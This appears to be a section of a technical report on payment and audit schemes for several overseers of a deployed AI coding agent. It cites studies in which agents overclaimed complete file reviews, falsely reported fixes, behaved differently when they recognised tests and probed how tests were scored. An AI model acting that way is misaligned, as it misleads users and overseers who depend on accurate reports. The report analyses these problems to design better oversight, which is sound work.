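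None of these schemes catches an incident that nobody has noticed. To find such incidents, the auditor has to pick tasks at random, whatever anyone has claimed about them. The coordinator should then pay the bonus only for results that an audit confirms as clean. If the auditor checks a fraction q of tasks, the bonus has to be 2.5/q, and the agent's expected pay for careful work is 0.9q × 2.5/q = 2.25, however small q is. With q = 0.1, the agent gets 25 for a confirmed clean result and nothing for an unaudited one. A coordinator that noticed 10% of incidents and paid for every clean record would have to spend 24.75 per task, mostly on records that are very weak evidence of how the agent worked.

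At this rate, an audit that costs 0.5 would add only 0.05 per task, though externality payments can't recover the cost of review. It matters more that the agent can't predict which tasks will be audited and can't deceive the auditor. A bonus of 25 gives the agent a strong incentive to deceive the auditor, so Townsend's assumption that an audit always reveals the truth is least safe where the bonus is largest.

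### Reports after the event

The remaining remedy is to make the final payments only after the participants have observed what they got from the decision. This helps because an overseer's value may depend on something that only another overseer knows. For example, the regulator's gain from careful work depends on how much care improves the results, and the developer may know this best. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, recounts that earlier work had found efficient design impossible in such cases when the parties' private information is independent. Mezzetti shows that delaying the final payments in this way makes it possible.

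For the coding agent, a payment rule of this kind could base the developer's bill on the value the regulator reports afterwards instead of the regulator's expected value. Suppose both value a clean result at 1.5. If the coordinator orders careful work, the developer pays 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, less whatever the regulator says it gained. The bill is then 0.25 after a clean result and 1.75 after an incident. If p is the true chance of a clean result with careful work, the developer's average net gain is 3p − 1.75. With hasty work, the developer pays 0.75, less the regulator's reported gain, and nets 0.75 on average. The developer therefore prefers care if p is at least 0.83, which is exactly when care raises welfare. It has no reason to mislead the coordinator about p, and the coordinator doesn't need its own estimate of p.

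With this change, the overseers pay more in total after an incident (3.5) than after a clean result (0.5), so giving the money straight to the agent would reward it for incidents. A broker would have to collect the payments and fund the agent's bonus separately. An incident would also hurt each overseer twice, through the damage and the payment.

The developer's honesty now also depends on the regulator's. If the regulator misstates what it gained, the developer's payoff no longer matches total welfare, and the developer may do best by misreporting p. The regulator's later report changes only the developer's bill, so the regulator has no financial reason to lie or to be accurate. It also can't report a loss it hasn't discovered. A data leak may take months to discover, and the coordinator would have to keep the accounts open until then.

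## Whether overseers of deployed models can verify outcomes

Every remedy for a faulty record requires someone to find out what happened. So far, this report has used "incident" for anything that can go wrong with the coding agent's work, including a failed test, a badly designed module, a data leak and a loss to strangers. These differ greatly in how soon anyone can detect them and how much detection costs. In 2026, overseers of deployed models can verify some outcomes well enough to base payments on them, but for many others they rely on what the agent or its developer tells them.

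### Results that a test can check at once

The easiest outcomes to verify are those that a program can check, such as whether code compiles or passes a set of tests. The coordinator can run the check, and any overseer that doubts the result can run it again.

The agent's own report is a poor substitute for verifying the outcome. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compares what agents reported after robot-control tasks with an automatic verifier's verdict. Three configurations made 75 attempts each. The last column is calculated from the counts.

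| Configuration | Attempts that succeeded | Failures reported as successes | Chance that a reported success was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 55 | 3 of 20 | 95% |
| Opus, reference setup | 37 | 13 of 38 | 73% |
| Opus, Claude Code | 34 | 11 of 41 | 73% |

If a coordinator used the second configuration's reports as its record instead of running the verifier, it would miss a third of the failures, so the coding agent's bonus would have to rise by more than half.

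The tests themselves can be faulty, though. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, maintains a set of tasks for measuring how long a piece of work a model can complete. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring contained an error, or a model could earn the score without doing the work. Specialists had already checked these tasks and still had to repair or discard about a third of them. METR could re-estimate its results afterwards, but a coordinator that had paid out on a faulty test would have to recover the money.

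Overseers also have to agree on the tests before the work starts and hide at least some of those tests from the agent. METR found in August 2026 that AI agents taking a test had tried to learn how it was scored.

### Results that take work to check

No program can fully determine whether code is well designed, a security review was thorough or advice was sound. A person has to examine the work but is tempted to read the agent's summary instead.

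*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading such summaries can be. The researchers gave twelve models five review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and asked the agents to report what their review had covered. Every task was feasible, and the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers then checked records of tool calls to see which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it had appeared in a tool's output.

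| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed some files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed some files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed some files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Someone who read only the summaries would have found no admitted gap in up to 988 of these runs, but at most 37% of those reviews had covered every file.

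Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. When Claude Opus 5 left files unopened, it either admitted this or explicitly claimed to have covered everything, while Grok-4.6 mostly didn't mention the unopened files. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the exact rates may have changed.

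Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of sessions between developers and coding agents and checked 435 of the agents' reports against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). In a separate collection of claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected, 69% overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database so that the necessary tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run.

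After a user challenged a claim, settling the matter took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The total time was longer, because the 12.7 minutes exclude the time the user spent reading and thinking. Both averages cover only cases in which a user noticed something wrong.

Automation could reduce the cost of checking outcomes. Yang and colleagues built a detector from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's actions. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector is good enough to help an auditor decide where to look, but it only checks whether a report matches the record, so an honest report of bad work would pass. The agents that wrote the test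 reports also had no financial reason to fool the detector.

Longer tasks make outcomes harder to verify. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The same update includes tasks that need expert judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. The staff considered none of them useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A borderline verdict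 is a serious problem for a payment scheme, because an overseer who must pay 1.25 more when the work passes will want it to fail, and no test can settle the dispute.

### From test results to real work

The coordinator also has to estimate the outcome probabilities from tests or past use, and such evidence can be sparse for long tasks. In the January version of its task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

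Good test results may also not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These are one commentator's calculations, and the tasks differ in more than their setting. Still, a coordinator that took its probabilities from a benchmark could be badly wrong about real work.

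Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it believes someone is watching, or badly because it believes a simulation has no real consequences. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell test prompts from deployment prompts by reading the internal activity of each of six models, although this alone doesn't show that the models acted on the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

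Some evidence points the other way. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they thought they were being observed. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, argues that different tests measure different kinds of awareness. An overseer therefore has to check whether a particular model cheats on tests, rather than assume that it does or doesn't.

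A model that recognizes tests would be a particular problem for random audits. Suppose the auditor checks 10% of the coding agent's tasks, and the agent recognizes all of them and works carefully on those but hastily on the rest. If 90% of its careful results and 50% of its hasty ones are clean, the auditor would find 90% of the checked results clean, while the true figure across all tasks would be 54%. To reduce this risk, the auditor should pick tasks from the agent's ordinary work after the agent has finished them.

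### Harm that is rare or slow to appear

A security breach may be easy to recognize once found, but finding it can take months. Breaches are also rare, so even a perfect record of them is weak evidence of how the agent worked.

Suppose careful work leads to a breach in 1 task out of 10,000 and hasty work in 5 out of 10,000. Care still costs the agent 1 per task but lowers the chance of a breach by only 0.0004, so its pay must be 1/0.0004 = 2,500 higher when there is no breach. If the agent can't owe money, the overseers have to pay it almost 2,500 per task on average for work that costs it 1. If its operator can owe money, a fine of 2,500 per breach would be enough, but the operator's bond would have to stay in place until any breach would probably have surfaced.

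A careful agent is easier to tell from a hasty one over a larger number of tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, a careful agent has a 37% chance of causing no breach, compared with less than 1% for a hasty one. The company that hosts the agent may see that many tasks, but a single business customer probably doesn't, which is one reason for overseers to pool their outcomes.

Overseers also have to trace a breach to the task that caused it. By the time someone discovers it, people and other agents may have changed the code many times, and the developer, the user and the regulator will each have an interest in where the blame falls.

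### Effects on third parties

Some people an agent affects aren't overseers. Their losses count toward declared welfare only if an overseer, such as the regulator, includes them in its report, and nobody asks them whether an incident occurred.

When the harm has an identifiable victim, a court can establish what happened. Under US law, a company that fails to take reasonable care in choosing or supervising an agent can be liable if the agent harms someone else (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). A court that applies this standard examines how much care the company took, which is close to the hidden action, and it can compel the parties to produce evidence. Its ruling could therefore serve as a verified outcome, but it would usually arrive years after the task.

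Diffuse effects have no obvious claimant. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists, as one risk of AI agents, harmful changes in labour practices and social norms as people delegate more economic activity to them. To make one agent's payment depend on such a change, the coordinator would have to know how the labour market would have developed without that agent. No record could show this, however long the coordinator waited.

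### Who holds the evidence

The developer usually has the fullest record, because it can log every tool call and compare thousands of sessions. Users see the results of their own tasks, and a regulator sees mainly what others send it.

Overseers can't verify everything even with a complete log. Rauba and colleagues point out that an agent typically composes its explanation of a decision afterwards, and that the supervisor usually can't see the reasoning that led to the decision. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the 395 claims they started with, all of which agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, because the records didn't show the state of the work.

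Users' complaints are useful but incomplete evidence of what an agent did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had described, and in 679 of them (10.3%) the agent had misstated what it had done. One agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. Only users who discover a problem can complain about it, so an agent that conceals its failures well would receive fewer complaints than one that admits them.

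METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work was the most thorough outside examination of a developer in 2026, and it shows how far a well-placed evaluator can get. It concerned the pace of research rather than the results of individual tasks, but the difficulty with evidence is the same. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data.

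In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and METR reported that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence.

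The redactions left outsiders with weaker evidence for judging the result. The public part of the case relied heavily on benchmark scores, from which METR estimated a rate of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR offered more than one explanation for the gap. Readers who preferred the lower figure could not see the redacted evidence that had persuaded METR.

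An earlier Anthropic document, its August risk report, shows why such differences could matter for payments. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a payment had depended on whether the speed-up reached 2, a regulator with only the public version would have had little reason to question Anthropic's statement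 that it had not.

In Georgiadis's terms, the evidence was observable but not verifiable, because METR saw it but couldn't show it to anyone else. Overseers could solve this by agreeing in advance to accept an evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. They would then need to look closely at how independent the evaluator is. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. It added a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

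### What the law makes developers report

Some developers have a legal duty to report serious incidents, so a regulator doesn't have to rely entirely on their goodwill. However, these duties cover only the worst outcomes.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition includes deaths and injuries that result from a loss of control over a model or from the theft of its weights. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An ordinary data leak, or an agent falsely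 telling a user that it has read a file, falls far below this threshold.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report such an incident after becoming aware of it, and less time for the gravest cases. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. A coding agent doesn't count as high-risk merely because it writes software, so for most of its work only the Article 55 duty could apply, and only to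 the provider of the underlying model.

Under both laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so neither law requires a report of a failure that the developer hasn't found. The laws also don't give the other overseers a shared record. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymized summaries, which couldn't be used to work out payments for a particular task. Users may know that something went wrong without knowing whether the developer reported it.

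The reports would also become less reliable if payments depended on them. A developer that owes money after an incident would have a reason to decide that a doubtful case falls short of the legal definition. Penalties for unreported incidents reduce this incentive, but an authority can impose them only if it learns of the incident some other way.

### Paying for each resolved request

Some companies already charge for AI agents by result. Customer support is the best-known example, and the amount charged depends on who defines the result. Under the terms Intercom published in 2025 for its support agent, Fin, a business paid $0.99 for each "resolution". A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help.

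The second part of the definition counts a conversation as resolved even when the customer gives up and leaves. Suppose 100 customers contact the agent and it solves 60 of their problems. Of the other 40, 15 ask for a person and 25 give up and leave. The business pays for 85 resolutions, or $84.15, which comes to $1.40 for each problem the agent solved. Only 15 of the 40 failures appear in the record. If the agent made it harder to reach a person, so that 10 of those 15 customers also gave up, the bill would rise to $94.05 even though the agent had solved no more problems.

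Under a rule like this, the parties can settle a billing dispute by reading the conversation log, which shows whether the customer asked for more help. But the business can't get a refund by showing that a customer left unhappy, because payment under the contract doesn't depend on whether the customer was happy. The definition makes the outcome easy to verify by replacing what the business cares about with something simpler.

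The business could narrow the gap by contacting a random sample of silent customers, or by refusing to pay if a customer returns with the same problem within a week. Both changes would delay the final bill, and the first would cost money. Several overseers may also want different definitions. For example, a regulator of financial advice would care whether the agent's answer was correct, while the bank that uses the agent might be content if the customer didn't call back.

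### Which outcomes could support payments now

Payments could already be based on results that a program can check, provided that the overseers choose the tests together, someone other than the agent's operator runs them, and the agent can't see all of them beforehand. For code quality and advice, payments could be based on random checks by an independent reviewer, if the overseers agree in advance to accept the reviewer's verdict and the stakes justify the cost. A customer's silence or the agent's own summary is too weak as evidence in either case.

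Rare harm is a poor basis for payment on individual tasks. A bond or an insurance policy could cover a serious breach once someone had confirmed it, but between breaches the coordinator would learn almost nothing about how the agent worked. Diffuse effects on society would provide no verified result on which to base payment, so overseers would have to control the agent's behaviour by other means.

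For some kinds of work, verifying the action directly is a more promising option. Smyth and colleagues could establish which files an agent had opened without expert judgment, because the tool calls were on record. If all overseers trust a log that records whether the agent took the steps that make up careful work, those steps are no longer hidden. The coordinator can then use the ordinary VCG rule for them and pay the agent its cost of 1 instead of an expected 2.25. With two overseers, the minimum stake that each must be known to have falls from 1.125 to 0.5.

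The log would have to be outside the developer's sole control, and the steps would have to be hard to fake. Smyth and colleagues count a file as opened when one unique line of it appears. An agent given a bonus by that measure could earn it by printing only one such line from each file.

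## What to use when overseers collude, cannot pay or cannot verify

The proof that a VCG scheme is truthful assumes that each overseer acts alone under one name, has a fixed valuation and can pay what it owes. If any of these assumptions fails, the coordinator has to repair the scheme or use a different one, even with a perfect record of outcomes.

### Overseers who exaggerate together

Two overseers who agree to report 2.6 each owe nothing under the ordinary VCG rule, because neither report changes the decision. If each truly values a clean result at 1.5, each gains 1.35 instead of the 0.95 it would get by reporting honestly. Basing payments on outcomes doesn't remove this gain. Under the externality contract, each pays 0.26 after a clean result and receives 2.34 after an incident, which averages zero with a careful agent. The agent bears the difference, and its expected loss rises from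 0.2 to 1.

Such an agreement is easy to keep because neither overseer can gain by breaking it, whereas members of an ordinary cartel often can. Once the regulator has reported 2.6, the developer pays nothing no matter what it reports, so it can help the regulator in return without paying for it.

*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) proposes a remedy that adjusts the part of each payment determined only by the others' reports, so that a participant's gain, averaged over its possible values, is the same whatever the others report. If the developer's value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, Clarke's rule gives an honest developer an average gain of 0.6 when the regulator reports 1.5 and 0.9 when the regulator reports 2.6. Charging the developer 0.3 more in the second case removes its benefit from the regulator's higher report.

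The paper also shows that this protection holds only if nobody can base a report on another participant's actual value. A regulator that knows when the developer's value is 1.5 can exaggerate only then, and the developer gains 1.05 instead of 0.95. Two overseers that regularly discuss the agent could easily arrange this.

A known minimum stake gives firmer protection. In the contract that uses one, each overseer pays, on average, the stake plus its externality payment. Colluding overseers can avoid only the externality payment, though they could still make the agent do careful work that isn't worth its cost.

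### One overseer under several names

An overseer without a partner can invent one. Suppose the developer registers a subsidiary as a separate overseer, while the regulator honestly reports 1.5.

| Developer's true value | What it reports | Action chosen | Developer pays in total | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 under one name | careful | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 under each of two names | careful | 0.2 | 1.15 |
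| 1.5 | 1.1 under each of two names | careful | 0 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 under one name | hasty | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 under one name | careful | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 under each of two names | careful | 0 | 0.45 |

The developer can halve its bill by splitting its honest value between two reports. If it exaggerates both reports, it can also pay nothing and impose careful work that lowers welfare from 1.0 to 0.8.

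Auctions have the same weakness. In an example from *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019), two bidders each want a pair of items, which the first values at 0.8 and the second at 1.0. The second bidder wins and pays 0.8. If it instead entered under two names and bid 0.5 for one item under each, it would pay 0.3 per item, or 0.6 in total. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) describes an energy market in which one bidder uses two false bids to collect $600 twice for 800 megawatts.

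*On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) proves that in auctions where each bidder adds less to welfare when more bidders take part, those who would lose by bidding honestly gain nothing from collusion or false names. The theorem does not cover the coding agent's overseers, because one overseer can add more when another takes part. A developer with a value of 1.5 adds 0.75 to welfare on its own but 0.95 alongside a regulator with the same value, because together they can justify careful work.

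Rules designed to withstand false names exist, but *VCG Under False-name Attacks* describes low welfare as their main disadvantage. For a small group of institutions, it is simpler to check identities and treat companies under common ownership as one overseer. A minimum stake also discourages false names. If each of two overseers must pay a stake of at least 1.125, a second name would cost the developer at least 1.125 more and bring it less than 1 in return. With ten overseers, the stake could be as low as 0.225, and a false name might again be worth buying.

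### Stakes that money does not measure

An honest overseer may be unable to pay. Suppose a user values a clean result at 1.5 but has only 0.2 to spend. If the other overseer also values it at 1.5, careful work is worth 0.6 more to the user than hasty work, but the user would have to pay 0.4 for it. Because the user can't pay that much, it has to report a value below 1.0 and accept hasty work. Honest reporting is no longer the user's best policy, even though it understands the rule and nobody else has lied.

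Other users could pay but have good reason not to because money matters more to them. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that willingness to pay is hard to link to utility when people's wealth is unequal. A poor user might honestly report 0.5 for an incident-free result that matters as much to them as it does to a company reporting 1.5. The VCG rule would elicit truthful reports of what each is willing to pay, but those reports wouldn't show that the result matters equally to both.

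The coordinator can correct for this by giving overseer i a weight λ. It counts the overseer's report λ times when it chooses the action, then divides the externality payment by λ. The overseer's net gain, multiplied by λ, is

λvᵢ(a*) + W₋ᵢ(a*) − maxₐ W₋ᵢ(a),

so an honest report still leads to the action it wants. With a weight of 3, the user's 0.5 counts as 1.5. The coordinator orders careful work and charges the user 0.4/3, or about 0.13, for an improvement worth 0.2 to it. The weight must not depend on the user's report, so somebody has to decide in advance how much each overseer's money should count. The scheme also collects less.

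Weights are a poor solution for regulators. Under the externality contract, a regulator with a value of 4 would receive 3.6 after every incident, so a body meant to prevent incidents would earn money from them. Some of its duties also concern things a developer should not be able to buy, such as permission to break the law. If the coordinator can see the agent's actions, it can remove the illegal ones before it asks for reports, and the VCG rule stays truthful for the rest. If the actions are hidden, the coordinator needs another way to prevent illegal ones, because the externality contract rewards whichever action has the highest declared welfare, even if that action is illegal.

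### When a language model writes the report

An overseer might let a language model report on its behalf. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) claims to prove that the VCG rule then fails, because the same model can have different preferences under different prompts. In the proof, a model prefers outcome a under its actual prompt and a′ under another. The paper argues that this model can gain by reporting the valuation it would have had under the other prompt.

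The argument doesn't work with Clarke's payments. Let D be the model's value for a minus its value for a′ under its actual prompt, and let α be the same difference in everyone else's combined value. A false report that changes the outcome from a to a′ lowers the model's value by D and raises its charge by α, so the model gains only if D + α is negative. But D + α can't be negative, because the coordinator chose a after the honest report for its higher total value.

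Guo reaches the opposite conclusion because the payment formula in the proof has its sign reversed, so it charges participants for benefiting others and pays them for doing harm. Under this formula, a developer who values a clean result at 0.5 would receive 0.4 for reporting 1.5 and imposing careful work, so it would lie.

The theorem doesn't show that VCG fails for language models, because the proof keeps the valuation fixed at the one the actual prompt produces, and VCG is truthful for any fixed valuation. This still relies on the usual assumption that an overseer has a fixed valuation.

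That assumption can still cause trouble. If a change of wording makes the developer's model report 0.5 instead of the true 1.5, the developer's gain falls from 0.95 to 0.75. No payment rule can prevent this, because the error doesn't come from an incentive to misreport. Anyone who can insert text into the prompt could cause the same error deliberately. The developer could avoid it by setting the number directly, or by fixing the prompt in advance and checking that other wordings give similar answers.

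Guo also recommends "obviously strategy-proof" rules, in which the worst result of an honest choice is at least as good as the best result of any other choice. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem. In 500 games that needed at most two steps of lookahead, Guo found that GPT-4 departed from the best play about 16% of the time and Claude 3 Opus about 13%. Both models are now old, but a simpler question is easier for any reporter to answer correctly. For example, once the regulator has submitted a sealed report of 1.5, the coordinator could make the developer a take-it-or-leave-it offer of careful work for 0.4. However, the price reveals the regulator's report.

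### Strategyproof rules without payments

Overseers who can't or shouldn't pay could vote instead. A voting rule is strategyproof if honesty is a dominant strategy for every voter. Without payments, such rules can't measure how much each overseer cares. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method of training on feedback from k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare.

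The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to that theorem, unless the voters' possible preferences are restricted, a strategyproof voting rule either follows one fixed voter or chooses between only two fixed options. That voter may disagree with everyone else, and both options may be nearly worthless.

The paper's median-based algorithm avoids the theorem by restricting what the model can do. It describes behaviour by d features and takes the median of the annotators' weights for each feature. If each annotator makes n comparisons, and these cover the possible behaviours well, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). With k annotators, one part of the welfare loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/k), while another grows with k but shrinks with n. The method therefore suits large groups that answer many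 questions. With only a developer and a regulator, the √(d/k) part stays large.

The algorithm also requires that the model can combine features freely within their ranges. For example, a coding agent must be able to become more thorough without slowing down, which is often impossible.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for strategyproof rules differently. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Each possible model then has an "impact", a list of numbers summarising how its choices affect everyone, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers.

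They show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. The other participants' reports determine which impacts are on a person's menu, and the rule gives that person their favourite impact on it. The VCG rule works the same way, but its menu has prices. When the regulator reports 1.5, the developer can have hasty work for nothing or careful work for 0.4.

Wojtowicz and colleagues then describe two kinds of strategyproof rule that need no prices:

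- **Voting by issue.** Participants vote separately on each question the model will face, such as whether to patch a function or rewrite it. More votes for an answer can never make the model less likely to give it. Only the direction of a vote counts, so exaggeration has no effect.
- **Random dictatorship.** The designer gives each participant a probability before seeing any reports, then draws one person and follows their preferences. A single trained model can reproduce the same average welfare for everyone, exactly or as closely as desired, by giving different answers with suitable probabilities.

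Neither majority voting nor a random dictatorship takes account of how strong each overseer's preferences are. Suppose three overseers share the coding agent, and careful work causes a delay that each counts as a loss of a third of a unit. They value a clean result at 5, 0.5 and 0.5. Careful work gives the first overseer a net gain of 1.67 and each of the others a net loss of 0.13, for a total gain of 1.4, but the other two would outvote the first and choose haste. A random dictatorship with equal weights would choose careful work only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when more than one person's welfare counts, the worst-case loss from a random dictatorship has no limit.

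The losses were much smaller in the data on real preferences, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. The extreme pattern of a few people with intense preferences against a mildly opposed majority didn't arise there. But in the data on language models, which came from 2,387 annotators, the random dictatorship still left some people worse off than a model that chose at random.

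A designer can prevent such harm by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person and maximising total welfare subject to those minimums. This protects people who can't pay, and it has the same effect as giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't prove that the method is strategyproof, and the extra weight gives people a reason to overstate how badly a decision would hurt them.

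They also find that ordinary training on pooled feedback becomes a form of voting by issue, and so strategyproof, if annotators always choose the answer they prefer and the model later faces the same mix of questions. The evidence that annotators can gain by misreporting applies when their honest choices vary. If an annotator would honestly choose an answer 60% of the time, training picks up that weak preference, and the annotator can gain influence by choosing it every time.

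### Preferences shown through work

Another way to learn what people want is to watch what they do when their own results are at stake. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people work, infers their preferences and then acts for the whole group. People may work in a misleading way to influence the robot, but they have to live with the results of that work.

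In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work. Let β be the importance of a person's own work relative to the robot's. They show that if rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, honesty is optimal for everyone when β is greater than M. For a single choice, this holds because a person who misleads the robot gives up at least one unit of reward on their own work, which is worth β, and gains at most M from the robot's choice.

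Suppose a programmer values their favourite library at 3, their second choice at 2 and the third at 0. They expect the agent to adopt the third unless they vote for the second by using it themselves. Voting this way loses them β and gains them 2, so they work honestly if β is above 2. A lower β also helps. For an election with three voters and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a voter's best choice depends on the other votes for a third of possible preferences when β is 0, but for only a ninth when β is 1.

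Even honest choices leave out information. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it, so the robot wouldn't learn that both find it acceptable. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people choose repeatedly and rewarding them only the first time they pick each option, so that they also reveal their second and third choices. With M options, the robot's choice is then at worst within a factor of about √(M log M) of the best.

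The collegiality condition is hardest to meet where AI agents do most of the work. The first paper points out that people's own work matters more as they give more demonstrations and less as the robot acts more often. If a coding agent completes a thousand tasks for each one that a user does by hand, β is about 0.001. A regulator that writes no software has no work to show. The method suits the early stage of a deployment best, when experienced users still do much of the job themselves.

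### Pooling weak signals across tasks

When overseers can verify each outcome but a single outcome is too little evidence of how the agent worked, they can judge many tasks together. In *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026) consider principals who each give the same agent a separate task, share their outcomes and pay under one joint contract.

With a single task, the coding agent needs a bonus of 2.5 for a clean result, so careful work costs the overseers 2.25 on average. With two tasks, they could pay a single bonus only if both results are clean. The chance of this is 0.81 if the agent is careful on both and 0.25 if it is hasty on both. A bonus of 2/0.56, or about 3.57, is then enough, and it costs the overseers about 1.45 per task on average. The agent also wouldn't gain by taking care on only one task.

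Bhaskar and colleagues prove that with enough identical tasks, the principals can keep almost all of the welfare gain. Their contract pays a lump sum slightly larger than the total cost of good work if the mix of outcomes is close to what good work would produce, and nothing otherwise. For 1,000 coding tasks, the agent would receive 1,001 if between about 827 and 973 results were clean.

The range has to be wide enough that a careful agent almost never falls outside it by bad luck, so an agent can rush some tasks and still stay within it. The proof's bound allows an agent to rush up to about 36% of 1,000 tasks, but only 4.4% of 100,000. The shortfall in the principals' total gain, as a share of welfare, shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log k/k) for k tasks. When tasks differ from one another, finding the best joint contract is computationally intractable in general, even with three actions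 and three outcomes per task.

Bhaskar and colleagues assume that the principals already know all the rewards, costs and probabilities and want to maximise their total gain, so this result doesn't elicit anyone's private preferences. The agent can also choose a different action for each principal, so the principals never have to agree on one. If a developer and a regulator shared one agent and kept their values private, each could still understate its value and leave the other to fund the lump sum.

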